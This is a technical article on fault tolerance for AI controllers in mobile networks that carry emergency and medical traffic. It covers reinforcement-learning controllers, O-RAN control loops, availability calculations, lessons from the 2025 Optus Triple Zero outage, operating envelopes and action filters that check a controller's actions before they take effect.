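# Reliability and Fault Tolerance of AI Controllers in Networks Carrying Emergency and Medical Traffic

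## What these controllers do and which traffic depends on them

A mobile network connects phones and other devices by radio to the telephone system and the internet. Its software constantly adjusts settings such as transmit power and each user's share of radio capacity. For decades, engineers wrote the rules for these adjustments by hand. Operators are now giving some of these decisions to learned controllers, which are software trained on data or in simulation to choose settings. The older, deterministic software is called conventional logic, and many designs keep it as a backup that can take over from the learned controller.

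According to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), earlier machine learning models in telecom supplied predictions and recommendations, and people or deterministic software made the final decision. In newer designs, the model's output goes into the network without that step. The same networks carry emergency calls, first-responder radio and medical data, so engineers need to know how often the output can be wrong and what happens when it is.

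### The network and its settings

A call begins with a radio signal from the phone to a base station, which covers one or more areas called cells. The base stations and the software that runs them form the radio access network, or RAN. The RAN connects to the core network, a set of servers that check the subscriber's identity, track the device's location and route calls and data. An emergency call goes from there to the centre that answers 112, 911 or 999. If the caller is moving, the network passes the connection from one cell to the next, a step called handover.

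In newer networks, a base station is usually divided into a radio unit near the antenna, a distributed unit for the lower-layer protocols, and a centralized unit for the higher layers (*Performance Characterization of dApps in Open Radio Access Networks*, 2026). The distributed unit contains the scheduler, which decides whose data goes out next.

Engineers have usually chosen the settings with planning tools, from a forecast of where users will be. Saxena and Kovesdy (2026), in *Real-World Applications of AI in LTE and 5G-NR Network Infrastructure*, argue that such forecasts go stale quickly, especially in rural areas, at temporary events and in emergency-response zones. (Both work for Beamlink, which sells base stations with learned control.) The settings a controller may take over include:

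- Radio shares. The base station divides time and frequency into small blocks and hands them out to devices. An operator can also reserve a share, called a slice, for one class of traffic. If the share is too small, packets queue or get lost.
- Handover thresholds. These fix how much stronger a neighbouring cell must be before a phone moves to it. Set too high, they leave the phone on a fading cell until the call drops. Set too low, they bounce it back and forth.
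- Transmit power and antenna tilt, which determine how far a cell reaches.
- Sleeping cells. At quiet hours the operator can switch cells off to save electricity, provided that the remaining ones cover the area.
- Routing, the choice of path for calls and data through the network. A bad choice overloads a link or sends traffic somewhere that cannot deliver it.

### How a learned controller works

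A controller might, for example, decide which cells to switch off at night. At each step it receives an observation, which might include the load on every cell and the signal strengths that phones report. It then outputs an action, such as switching off cell 14. Later, a separate program computes a reward, a single number that scores the result. Energy saved might raise the reward, and slow downloads might lower it.

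Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that turns this loop into a trained rule. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of the field, state the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ (the rule that maps situations to actions) with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

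Here $s_t$ is the state of the network at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

The simplest way to train such a policy, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action. The entry estimates the total reward to expect after taking that action in that state. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry:

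$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Suppose the table holds 5 for switching off cell 14 in light traffic. The controller switches the cell off, earns a reward of 2, and reaches a state whose best entry is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 11, which makes it 5.6. If the controller tries every action enough times and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the table converges to the correct values. The best action in each state is then the one with the largest entry.

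No table can hold all the states of a real network, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which uses the situations it was trained on to estimate values for new ones. This makes the method usable, but Lu and colleagues point out that training can become unstable or even diverge, and that the convergence guarantee for the table generally does not carry over.

The choice of reward matters for emergency traffic because training optimises only the reward. A voice call needs some tens of kilobits a second and a video stream several megabits, so a reward that counts delivered data gives the stream roughly a hundred times the weight of the call, even if the call is to an ambulance service. Designers can correct this with weights or hard limits, but only if they anticipate the problem. Measurements also reach the controller only after sampling, aggregation and transport,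 as Lu and colleagues note, so it always acts on partial and slightly old information about the network.

Training also poses a risk, because the algorithm learns that an action is bad by trying it. *Approaching AI-native RANs through generalization and scalability of learning* (Soldati, Ghadimi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the equipment maker Ericsson planned to handle this. Engineers would first test each algorithm fully in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the operator's network. They would then spread any live training over thousands of network entities, each contributing a few samples. Spreading the samples protects average performance but does not protect a caller whose handover is one of them.

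### Three speeds of control

The speed at which a controller must act largely determines where it runs, what it can measure and whether anyone can check its output in time. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that specifies open interfaces between parts of the RAN, distinguishes three kinds of control loop in ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026).

| Loop time | Where the controller runs | What it works from | Typical decisions |
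|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 ms | Inside the base station | Local radio measurements | Which device gets which radio block, and at what data rate |
| About 10 ms to 1 s | Near-real-time RIC, as an xApp | Recent measurements per cell and per user | Handovers, sharing of radio resources |
| 1 s or longer | Non-real-time RIC, as an rApp | Longer histories across many cells | Policies, antenna coverage, energy saving |

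A RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC) is a software platform that hosts control applications. Applications on the faster platform, the near-real-time RIC, are called xApps. Those on the slower one, which belongs to the operator's management system, are called rApps. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes how an rApp can pass policy guidance to the near-real-time RIC, whose xApps then send control messages to the base stations. The split is partly due to limits on data access. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) notes that some algorithms need raw radio samples, which the near-real-time RIC cannot obtain over its standard interface.

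The boundaries in the table are typical values, since the timing depends on the task. For stability, ETSI also requires that, for any one task, the slower loop take significantly longer than the faster loop beneath it. Otherwise the upper controller would change its guidance before the lower one had responded to the last change.

The open architecture is unfinished for control loops faster than 10 ms. So far, researchers have only proposed dApps, small applications that would run on or beside the base station's own units. Vendors' own products already use learned control at that speed. Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) describes models that run in base-station hardware and produce an output within microseconds. A member of staff could review an rApp's plan to put forty cells to sleep, but nobody can review each decision of a scheduler that makes one every half millisecond, so any check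 on those decisions also has to be software.

### The traffic at stake and the priority it already has

When someone calls an emergency number, the phone marks the call as an emergency during setup, and in many countries any network in range must carry it, even if the caller subscribes to a different one. First responders use push-to-talk, which lets a firefighter press a button and speak to a whole group at once. Much of responders' traffic has moved, or is moving, from dedicated radio systems to commercial networks. AT&T runs FirstNet for responders in the United States, and Elisa supplies the radio access for Virve 2, the Finnish equivalent.

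Medical traffic is more varied. An ambulance may send a heart trace or live video to the hospital so that staff can prepare before the patient arrives. Patients at home wear devices that report heart rhythm, blood oxygen or glucose. These devices send little data, and a one-minute delay may be harmless for some readings but serious for others.

Networks give priority at several points. When a cell is overloaded, the base station can broadcast an instruction that makes ordinary phones hold off connecting. Emergency calls and responders' devices are normally exempt. At admission, each connection has a priority from 1 (highest) to 15, with flags for whether it may displace other connections and whether they may displace it. The scheduler then ranks data flows by service class, and the standards define classes specifically for mission-critical push-to-talk. An operator can also reserve a network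 slice for responders or a hospital.

Readings from a home heart monitor often get no special handling from the network. They travel through the patient's phone as ordinary internet data, which the base station can't distinguish from game traffic.

Even where priority applies, it only ranks users for a cell's available capacity. A learned controller can change that capacity or take the cell out of service. An emergency call with the highest priority still fails if the only cell within reach is in sleep mode, or if a new antenna tilt has left the caller's street without signal. Existing priority rules therefore protect emergency traffic fairly well against congestion but much less well against bad coverage decisions.

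### Faults, failures and the arithmetic of availability

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a bug or a gap in training data. An error is the wrong internal state that a fault produces. A failure occurs when the service does not deliver what it should.

Suppose a sleep controller's training data contains no stadium evacuation. This gap is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. When an evacuation happens, the controller underestimates the load and keeps a cell off, which is an error. The network fails if calls from the stadium then do not connect, but not if a neighbouring cell picks them up. Fault tolerance is this ability to keep delivering correct service despite a fault.

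Reliability is the probability of uninterrupted correct service over a stated period. Availability is the share of time during which the service works. A year has about 525,960 minutes, so an availability of 99.999% allows 5.3 minutes of outage a year. At 99.9% the allowance is 8.8 hours. In terms of the average time to a failure (MTTF) and the average time to repair it (MTTR):

$$\text{Availability} = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

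If a controller fails once every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair, service is available 99.9% of the time. If the network can restore service in 36 seconds, availability rises to 99.999%. This is much of the case for fallback, the transfer of control from the learned controller to conventional logic, because engineers may find it easier to shorten outages than to prevent them.

Yearly availability doesn't show how long each outage lasts, though. A single outage of 5.3 minutes and 316 outages of one second each produce the same figure. The long outage could lead to a death if it happened at the wrong moment, while the short ones would cut off parts of hundreds of push-to-talk messages but leave most callers able to redial. The figure also means little without the name of the service it describes. In September 2025, emergency calls failed on the network of the Australian operator Optus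 while ordinary calls kept working.

Failure rates need a unit for similar reasons. If an xApp makes ten decisions a second and one in a million takes a cell out of service, it causes about 316 outages a year. The cell just meets 99.999% availability if each outage lasts one second, but if each lasts a minute, the cell is down for 5.3 hours a year and availability falls to 99.94%.

### What operators run in 2026

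Operators' announcements about AI in their networks do not always make clear whether the software is changing live settings, doing so only in a limited trial, or giving suggestions to staff.

The US operator Verizon is one of the clearer examples of live control. It reports that it has deployed a RIC from Qualcomm in its commercial network with an AI-based energy-saving application from Samsung, and that the combination saved energy, but it doesn't say how much. Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller* describes a national roll-out of a second platform, with the first deployments due to start before the end of 2026. One rApp for this platform has already adjusted antenna coverage in the live network. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*, written with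 heavy use of ChatGPT, puts the gain in downlink throughput at up to 8.9%, and notes that the companies have not disclosed the area, duration or baseline. Verizon wants to go further, and Blackman's (2026) *Where the agentic world kicks in* reports a move from scripted automation to AI that acts across network domains within guardrails the operator sets.

Ericsson began selling its learned base-station software in the second quarter of 2026. It cites "more than 15 deployments and trials worldwide", a figure that does not separate deployments from trials. *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026) reports that AT&T and Verizon have both measured gains in throughput, spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of radio spectrum) and coverage from AI-based features. AT&T had earlier let an outside developer's rApp change its live network, according to Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first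 third-party rApp on live production network* (2025), but the announcement does not establish that the rApp was learned.

Elisa, in Finland, is harder to classify. Tomás (2026), in *Elisa targets data center growth through fiber connectivity*, quotes Elisa's chief operating officer, Sami Komulainen, who credits "AI-driven automation" with cutting customer-impacting incidents by more than 80%. But conventional scripts may well account for much of the improvement, because Elisa has automated its network for over a decade, and an older account, Nokia's *The game changer*, already reports a 73% reduction and 51,000 automated tasks a day. The newer plans clearly involve learned software. TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks* describes AI agents for diagnosis and corrective action, and Elisa spoke in 2026 of a network that would "largely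 run itself".

The best-documented trials concern Ericsson's link-adaptation scheduler, which uses a neural network to predict radio conditions and choose the data rate. Ericsson (2026) announced in May that T-Mobile had moved it into large-scale trials on live traffic in the United States. In such trials, the scheduler sets the data rate for real users' calls. RF Globalnet's *T-Mobile 5G Advanced Network Achieves World First With Ericsson AI RAN Innovation* (2026) reports close to 10 percent more spectral efficiency and up to 15 percent more downlink throughput than rule-based methods. In Japan, SoftBank (2026) tested the scheduler on its commercial 5G network and found average gains of about 10 percent on both measures. SoftBank and Ericsson also evaluated robustness and stability, but published no numbers for either. AI-driven slicing is at an earlier stage. According to Amazon (2026),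 du and Orange are the first operators to explore a system from Nokia and Amazon Web Services.

Advice to staff is the least risky category. Two of the rApps that Verizon plans to add, a Cell Anomaly Detector and a Root Cause Explainer, appear to fit it because they find problems and suggest causes. A third, the Anomaly General Optimizer, may act on those findings. The companies have not published detailed specifications for any of the three.

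Very little public information shows how these controllers affect emergency traffic. The reported gains are in throughput, spectral efficiency, coverage, energy and incident counts, and none of the figures are given separately for emergency calls, push-to-talk or medical data. Emergency calls are also too few to move a network-wide average, so throughput could rise 10 percent whether more or fewer of them got through. Elisa's incident count comes closest to a measure of reliability, but it combines incidents of every kind. To settle the question, an operator would have to publish completion rates for emergency calls in the same cells with the learned controller on and off, over enough calls to show a difference.

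## Turning "emergency traffic must get through" into testable requirements

A completion rate for emergency calls means little until someone defines a failed call. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) gives Australia's official definition. A call to 000 ("Triple Zero"), the national emergency number, fails if someone starts it on a network and the network does not carry it to the Emergency Call Person, the company that answers such calls (currently Telstra). The department treats places with no signal from any carrier as a separate coverage problem, because nobody there can start a call.

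The distinction works for a remote valley, but a learned controller can remove signal from a place that had it. If it puts a village's only cell to sleep, nobody there can start a call, so the count of failed calls stays at zero. Such a controller also needs a coverage requirement, for example, that every location with signal before a sleep command still has signal after it.

### Limits, deadlines and probabilities

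The simplest requirement limits a single action. In words: the emergency slice never gets less than 10 percent of a cell's radio blocks. In symbols:

$$a_E(t) \ge 0.10 \quad \text{for every decision } t$$

Here $a_E(t)$ is the share that the controller assigns to the emergency slice in decision $t$. A program can check the limit from the proposed action alone, before the action takes effect. In a cell with 273 blocks, the slice needs at least 28, since 27 would be 9.9 percent. Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that calls connect, because ten percent may be too little in a disaster and a sleeping cell provides no capacity.

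A property over time covers what happens to the call. In words: every emergency call attempt is connected or rerouted within $T$ seconds. Engineers often write such properties in temporal logic:

$$\square\big(\text{attempt}(c) \rightarrow \lozenge_{\le T}\,(\text{connected}(c) \lor \text{rerouted}(c))\big)$$

The square means "at all times", the diamond means "at some moment in the next $T$ seconds", and $c$ stands for any emergency call. "Rerouted" has to mean that the call arrived by another path. If it only meant the network tried another path, the network could satisfy the formula by passing the call between two dead gateways.

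The deadline makes the property testable. With $T = 10$, one call still waiting after ten seconds is a counterexample. If the formula had no deadline, it would only require the call to connect eventually, and no test could refute that, because the call might still connect after the test ended. Passing tests cannot show that the property holds for every future call, which requires a formal proof.

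No radio network can meet this property without exception, because a caller may walk into a lift. A probabilistic target allows for some failures:

$$\Pr\big(c \text{ neither connected nor rerouted within } T \mid x \in E\big) \le p$$

In words, at most a fraction $p$ of emergency call attempts miss the deadline under conditions $x$ inside the operating envelope $E$. Converting $p$ into a number of calls makes it easier to choose. Australia's emergency service answers about 32,000 calls a day. With that many attempts, a $p$ of one in 1,000 means about 32 missed deadlines a day, and one in 100,000 means about one every three days. Smaller values of $p$ also take many more test calls to confirm.

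### 3GPP's targets for each class of traffic

Once a connection exists, engineers can take targets for its quality from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks. Its specification TS 23.501 assigns each common type of traffic a number, the 5QI, with a delay budget and a packet error rate. A lower priority number means that the scheduler serves the traffic sooner. (This ranking is separate from the admission priority of 1 to 15.)

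| Traffic | 5QI | Delay budget | Packet error rate | Default priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voice call | 1 | 100 ms | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Mission-critical push-to-talk voice | 65 | 75 ms | 1 in 100 | 7 |
| Signalling for mission-critical push-to-talk | 69 | 60 ms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Mission-critical video | 67 | 100 ms | 1 in 1,000 | 15 |
| Mission-critical data | 70 | 200 ms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 55 |
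| Factory automation | 82 | 10 ms | 1 in 10,000 | 19 |
| High-voltage electricity distribution, remote driving | 85 | 5 ms | 1 in 100,000 | 21 |

The last two rows belong to a group of nine for traffic that needs both speed and reliability, often called ultra-reliable low-latency traffic. The group's delay budgets range from 5 to 30 ms, and its error rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Voice tolerates more loss because a listener hardly notices 20 ms of missing sound.

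The delay budget covers the whole path between the phone and the gateway at the far side of the core network. For mission-critical voice and its signalling, 3GPP allots 10 ms of the budget to the core, so a controller in the RAN has 65 ms for voice and 50 ms for signalling. 3GPP requires 98 percent of voice packets to arrive within the budget and does not count late ones as lost. At 50 packets a second, a typical rate for speech, one packet may be late every second and another may be lost every two seconds. In the ultra-reliable group, late packets normally count as lost.

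Push-to-talk signalling belongs to a class without a guaranteed bit rate, and for that class the 98 percent rule applies only when the network is uncongested. A firefighter's request to speak has the highest default priority in the table, but it has no firm delay limit when a major incident congests the network. An operator who wants a firm limit has to add one, and 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0* describes the table's values as "guidelines" for configuring equipment.

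No row is specific to medical use, so an operator has to fit medical traffic into a general class or define its own. If an ambulance service sent a heart trace as mission-critical data, the trace would by default rank behind an ordinary phone call (priority 55 against 20, where the lower number ranks first). Only the network side, not the phone, may request a mission-critical class.

Emergency calls to 112, 911 or 000 have no row of their own either. The network normally carries them as ordinary voice and marks their urgency elsewhere. All of these targets apply only to packets on an established connection. A call that never connects sends no voice packets and therefore misses no voice target, so the operator also needs a deadline for connecting calls.

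### How a network-wide average hides a small class

If emergency calls make up a fraction $w$ of all calls, the network's overall completion rate is

$$S = (1-w)\,S_{\text{other}} + w\,S_{\text{emergency}}$$

If every emergency call fails, $S$ drops by at most $w$, which can be very small. The Australian operator Optus handles up to 51.3 million mobile calls on a typical day, according to *The Optus network outage*, a Parliament of Australia report on an earlier failure in 2023. Even if Optus carried all 32,000 of the country's daily emergency calls, $w$ would be about 0.06 percent. A 99.9 percent target for all calls permits 51,300 failures a day, so Optus could lose every emergency call in Australia and still meet the target, as long as no more than about 19,000 other calls failed.

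A reward averaged over all calls has the same weakness, because a gain of about 0.06 percent on other calls would make up for losing every emergency call. The remedy is to set a separate target for each class $k$ in each region $r$ and to judge the controller by the worst result:

$$\min_{k,r} S_{k,r} \ge 1-p$$

### The Optus outage of 18 September 2025

This outage began with a routine firewall upgrade that engineers at Optus and its contractor Nokia planned and carried out, and AI did not cause it. The outage is relevant here because a learned controller can make the same kind of change, taking equipment out of service on the assumption that traffic will be rerouted.

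TelSoc's *News and Events* describes the independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott into its emergency call outage. Shortly after midnight, engineers locked a voice gateway without first diverting its traffic. For about 14 hours, most emergency calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales failed. Of 605 callers, 84 got through by another path within Optus, 66 got through on a competitor's network, and 455 did not get through. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, government official James Chisholm linked the outage to three deaths.

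The number of failures depends on whether callers or attempts are counted. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), is suing Optus over 1,005 alleged failures to give callers access, a figure that may include repeated attempts by the same people. A requirement should state which it counts.

**Emergency calls did not reroute as ordinary calls did.** Phones quickly re-registered on other gateways for ordinary calls. Each emergency call needed a fresh registration, and the phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, carrier or radio technology. Optus's checks after the change missed this because normal calls were connecting, its chief executive, Stephen Rue, explained. The network should therefore have to meet the requirement that *before equipment goes out of service, test emergency calls from every affected area must complete without it*. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple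 Zero service outage* (2025) lists testing before network upgrades among the regulatory options under consideration. A controller that puts cells to sleep every night would need automated test calls that end before they reach the call centre, so that they don't burden the people answering 000.

**Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total.** Davis (2025), in *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure*, quotes Rue's statement that national call volumes "did not raise any red flags" and that no alarm existed for failed emergency calls. Telstra could not see the problem either. In iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, it describes 66 extra calls from Optus phones over 14 hours as "not discernible" among the usual traffic. Optus has since begun monitoring each state separately. The requirement might read: *the operator measures the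 failure rate of emergency calls in each region and raises an alarm if five of the last ten fail.*

Such an alarm would have worked quickly. The 605 callers averaged one every 83 seconds, so ten calls would take about 14 minutes to arrive, or longer at night. With three quarters of calls failing, the chance that at least five of ten fail is 98 percent. On a healthy network where 5 percent of calls fail (an assumed figure), that chance is about 6 in 100,000.

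The alarm also depends on what counts as a failure. Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025 but answered only 11.7 million. The rest were misdials, hang-ups and similar calls. If the monitor counted those as failures, the background rate would be 20 percent, and about 3 percent of healthy sets of ten would trigger the alarm. A better measure is whether the network delivered the call to the Emergency Call Person.

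Many phones needed 40 to 60 seconds to switch to another carrier's network for an emergency call, which the industry calls "camp-on". iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that Schott doubted people in an emergency would wait that long in silence. Optus's base stations were still transmitting, which caused part of the delay. A phone tries its own network first as long as it can find that network's signal, according to a Department of Infrastructure briefing.

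Optus could have shut down its transmitters to push phones onto other networks. New rules from November 2025 require this in some core network outages, but the department doubted they would have covered this one. Every service except Triple Zero was working, and a shutdown would have cut off those services.

Laboratory tests suggest a less drastic remedy. When the network rejected an iPhone's call within ten seconds, the phone typically retried by a second route and often succeeded. When the network didn't respond, the phone began searching for a 3G network, which Australia had switched off. A suitable requirement is therefore that *any network unable to carry an emergency call rejects it within a few seconds, and the deadline* $T$ *runs until some network has connected the caller.* The value of $T$ should reflect how long callers will wait. For now, a public campaign, which iTnews reported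 in August 2026, advises callers to hang up after about five seconds, redial and then stay on the line for up to 60 seconds.

**Optus had shortened a timer to fix an earlier fault.** The timer controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect before the phone looks for an alternative. Optus cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel 6a phones could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call. Other Australian carriers use 150 to 600 seconds. Schott identified the timer setting as the only significant difference between Optus and the other carriers, and Optus has gone back to 600 seconds. The short timer appears to have made camp-on less likely, but Schott called for further investigation of why so many calls failed to move to another network.

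Even if the timer turns out to have mattered little, *the operator should keep a test for every past emergency-call fault and rerun the whole set after any change to a setting or a trained model.* This matters more for learned controllers than for timers, because an engineer who edits a timer knows which setting has changed, whereas retraining can change a controller's decisions in situations nobody meant to affect.

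Schott's review of the outage lists ten mistakes and attributes them to "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* objects that the review blames individuals without asking why their choices made sense at the time. For instance, Nokia's engineers followed the procedure they had selected, which three reviewers had approved. The review does not explain why they selected a 2022 version that lacked the diversion step. An engineer isolated the firewall "to err on the side of caution".

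The criticism is persuasive, and it is a reason to set requirements for the network rather than demand more care from staff. A test call would have failed and exposed the missing diversion, whether the cause was carelessness, a confusing document or a learned controller.

### Writing down an operating envelope

A controller can meet all these requirements in tests and still break them in conditions that nobody tested. The operating envelope states where the evidence applies. In symbols, the operator's claim becomes

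$$\square\,(x_t \in E \rightarrow \text{the requirements hold})$$

where $x_t$ describes the conditions at time $t$. The formula promises nothing outside $E$, so the document must also specify what happens there, usually a transfer to conventional logic. Each condition needs a quantity that the network can measure while it is running. For a controller that puts cells to sleep, an envelope might look like this, with limits invented for illustration:

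| Condition | What the network measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Share of radio blocks in use in each cell, averaged over a minute | 75 percent |
| Mobility | Handovers into each cell per minute | 60 |
| Failed sites | Neighbouring base stations out of service | One |
| Missing data | Age of the newest report from each neighbour | 30 seconds |
| Disaster conditions | Emergency calls compared with the usual number for that hour | Three times |
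| | Base stations running on batteries | None |

The limits should lie inside the tested range, because a transfer takes time. Suppose engineers tested the controller up to 85 percent load, load can rise by 5 percentage points a minute, and waking the sleeping cells takes two minutes. The transfer then has to begin at 75 percent.

Engineers also have to test the conditions in combination. A controller that can handle high load or a failed site alone may not handle both when users from the failed site move to a busy neighbouring one. Five conditions at three levels each give 243 combinations. If engineers test only some of them, they should exclude the rest from the envelope or justify including them.

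Missing data needs a strict rule because an overloaded cell may stop sending reports. If the software fills the gap with a zero, the controller treats the cell as empty when it is most important for neighbouring cells to take some of its load. The safe rule is to treat unknown conditions as outside the envelope.

"Disaster" is hard to define in numbers. Australian carriers are testing a scheme that lets customers use one another's networks after fires, floods and storms, but by August 2026 they had not agreed on the thresholds for activating it. An envelope should use early signs such as those in the table rather than an official declaration, which may come hours late. It should also cover the sharing scheme, because a network's load may jump within minutes when it admits a competitor's customers.

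None of the conditions in the table would have revealed the Optus outage. The fault was in a gateway that a RAN controller does not observe, and ordinary traffic kept flowing. An envelope for a network that carries emergency calls must therefore also require that a test emergency call from the area has succeeded within, say, the past 15 minutes.

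## Checking and limiting each action before it takes effect

Inside its operating envelope, a learned controller can still propose a bad action. An action filter is a program between the controller and the network that tests each proposal before the base station receives it:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as a new set of slice shares.
2. The filter tests the proposal against fixed limits, such as a floor for the emergency slice and a maximum change per step.
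3. If the proposal meets every limit, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter corrects it, or replaces it with an action that engineers chose in advance.

The filter is ordinary code that works the same way however the controller produced its proposal. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without re-examining the filter, and the limits hold even if the new version proposes badly wrong actions.

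Replacing an unsafe action is simpler than correcting it and may work just as well. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in simulations of balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, and found that replacement performed better on average. Correction has a clearer advantage when only one share in an otherwise sound proposal is too low.

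### Finding the nearest allowed action

Correction is an optimisation problem. If $\hat{a}$ is the proposal and $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of actions that meet every limit at step $t$, the filter applies

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_t} \sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2$$

In words, it picks the allowed action with the smallest squared distance from the proposal. Suppose the emergency floor is 0.20 and no share may move by more than 0.10 in one step:

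| | Broadband | Emergency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous shares | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Proposal | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Allowed range | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Nearest allowed action | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The correction sets broadband to its upper limit and emergency traffic to its floor, which leaves 0.10 for other traffic. The squared distance is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.035. Keeping other traffic at 0.15 would force broadband down to 0.65 and raise the distance to 0.045. The correction therefore takes a third of the "other" slice's capacity, although the controller didn't propose changing it. If that slice carries hospital data, it needs its own floor.

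Clipping each share to its range and then rescaling the total to one can push a share back out of its range. Here clipping gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 1.05. Dividing by 1.05 leaves the emergency slice with 0.19, below its floor.

A filter can also enforce physical limits but omit service guarantees. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-cell network in which three protected users each had a guaranteed minimum rate of 2 megabits a second. One filter clipped and rescaled proposed actions to respect physical limits, such as transmit power, but did not enforce the guaranteed rates. Every action it produced was physically possible, yet at least one protected user fell below the guarantee in 65 to 92 percent of decision periods.

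### Limits that depend on a prediction

The filter can read a slice share directly from the proposal, but it has to predict the delay that the share will cause. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) uses a second model to predict the delay, and the filter chooses the action nearest to the proposal whose predicted delay is acceptable. This reduced violations by up to 93 percent compared with other controllers. Some violations remained, partly because the predictions were typically off by 4.4 ms and the limits were only 10 and 5 ms.

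Safety margins can absorb some of this error. *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that assumes more traffic and a weaker signal than predicted. If a low-latency user would miss the service target under those assumptions, the filter moves just enough radio blocks from broadband to meet it, up to a cap. At normal load, the complete controller missed 64 percent fewer deadlines than the best alternative. The filter's guarantee holds only if prediction errors follow the assumed distribution and a large enough transfer fits under the cap.

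### VeriRAN

*VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026) describes a filter for slice shares that the two built at TU Berlin. Once a second, two software agents each propose shares, one based on radio conditions and the other on service quality. The system averages the proposals and sends the result to the filter.

| | Broadband | Low-latency | AI and edge computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal floor | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
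| Floor under stress | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Safe action | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

No share may change by more than 0.20 per step. If measurements are stale, an attack flag is raised or conditions look very unfamiliar, the filter discards the proposal and blends the previous action with the safe one:

$$a_t = 0.45\,a_{t-1} + 0.55\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

If the low-latency slice previously had 0.25, it now gets 0.415, just above its floor under stress.

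The test bed consisted of two small NVIDIA computers. One simulated the radio network, and the other ran the agents and the filter. The scenarios were steady traffic, a burst of low-latency traffic, a change in radio conditions and corrupted measurements.

| Controller | Throughput (Mbps) | 99th-percentile delay (ms) | Low-latency violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 132.25 | 5.34 | 2.05% |
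| One agent, no filter | 133.77 | 77.69 | 7.30% |
| Two agents, no filter | 132.75 | 3.43 | 1.66% |
| Two agents with filter | 130.32 | 2.43 | 0.40% |

Adding the filter to the two agents cut violations by three quarters and throughput by about 2 percent. The filter altered about half of the proposals, clipping 42.6 percent and blocking 7.5 percent. Basaran and Dressler don't define the unit for violations. If the unit is control periods, 0.40 percent means about 14 violations an hour under these test conditions. Every controller also received the same sequence of states, so the test didn't capture how a bad decision in a live network would make the next second harder by causing packets to queue up.

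Blending avoids a sudden jump but delays protection. If each step keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the gap to the safe action, $\rho^n$ of the gap remains after $n$ steps. In VeriRAN $\rho$ is 0.45, and three steps close 90 percent of the gap. With a gentler $\rho$ of 0.8, closing 90 percent takes 11 steps. At one step a second, that is longer than the ten-second deadline used earlier as an example for connecting emergency calls. For an emergency slice, a designer may do better to jump straight to the safe action and accept the disruption to broadband.

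### A certificate for every action and a budget for overrides

*A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (Ibrahim and Nordin, 2026) requires a mathematical certificate before any action takes effect. The simulated scheduler chooses which of 30 devices may transmit on four channels in each time slot. A graph links every pair of devices that would interfere, and a schedule gets a certificate if it contains no linked pair. When a proposed schedule fails this check, the software builds a smaller one from it, adding one device at a time and skipping any that is linked to a device already added.

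The scheduler also has a budget for such overrides. It starts at 8, and overriding a proposal with several devices reduces it by 4. While the budget is below 6, only one device may transmit per slot, so a single such override triggers the restriction. The budget then recovers gradually.

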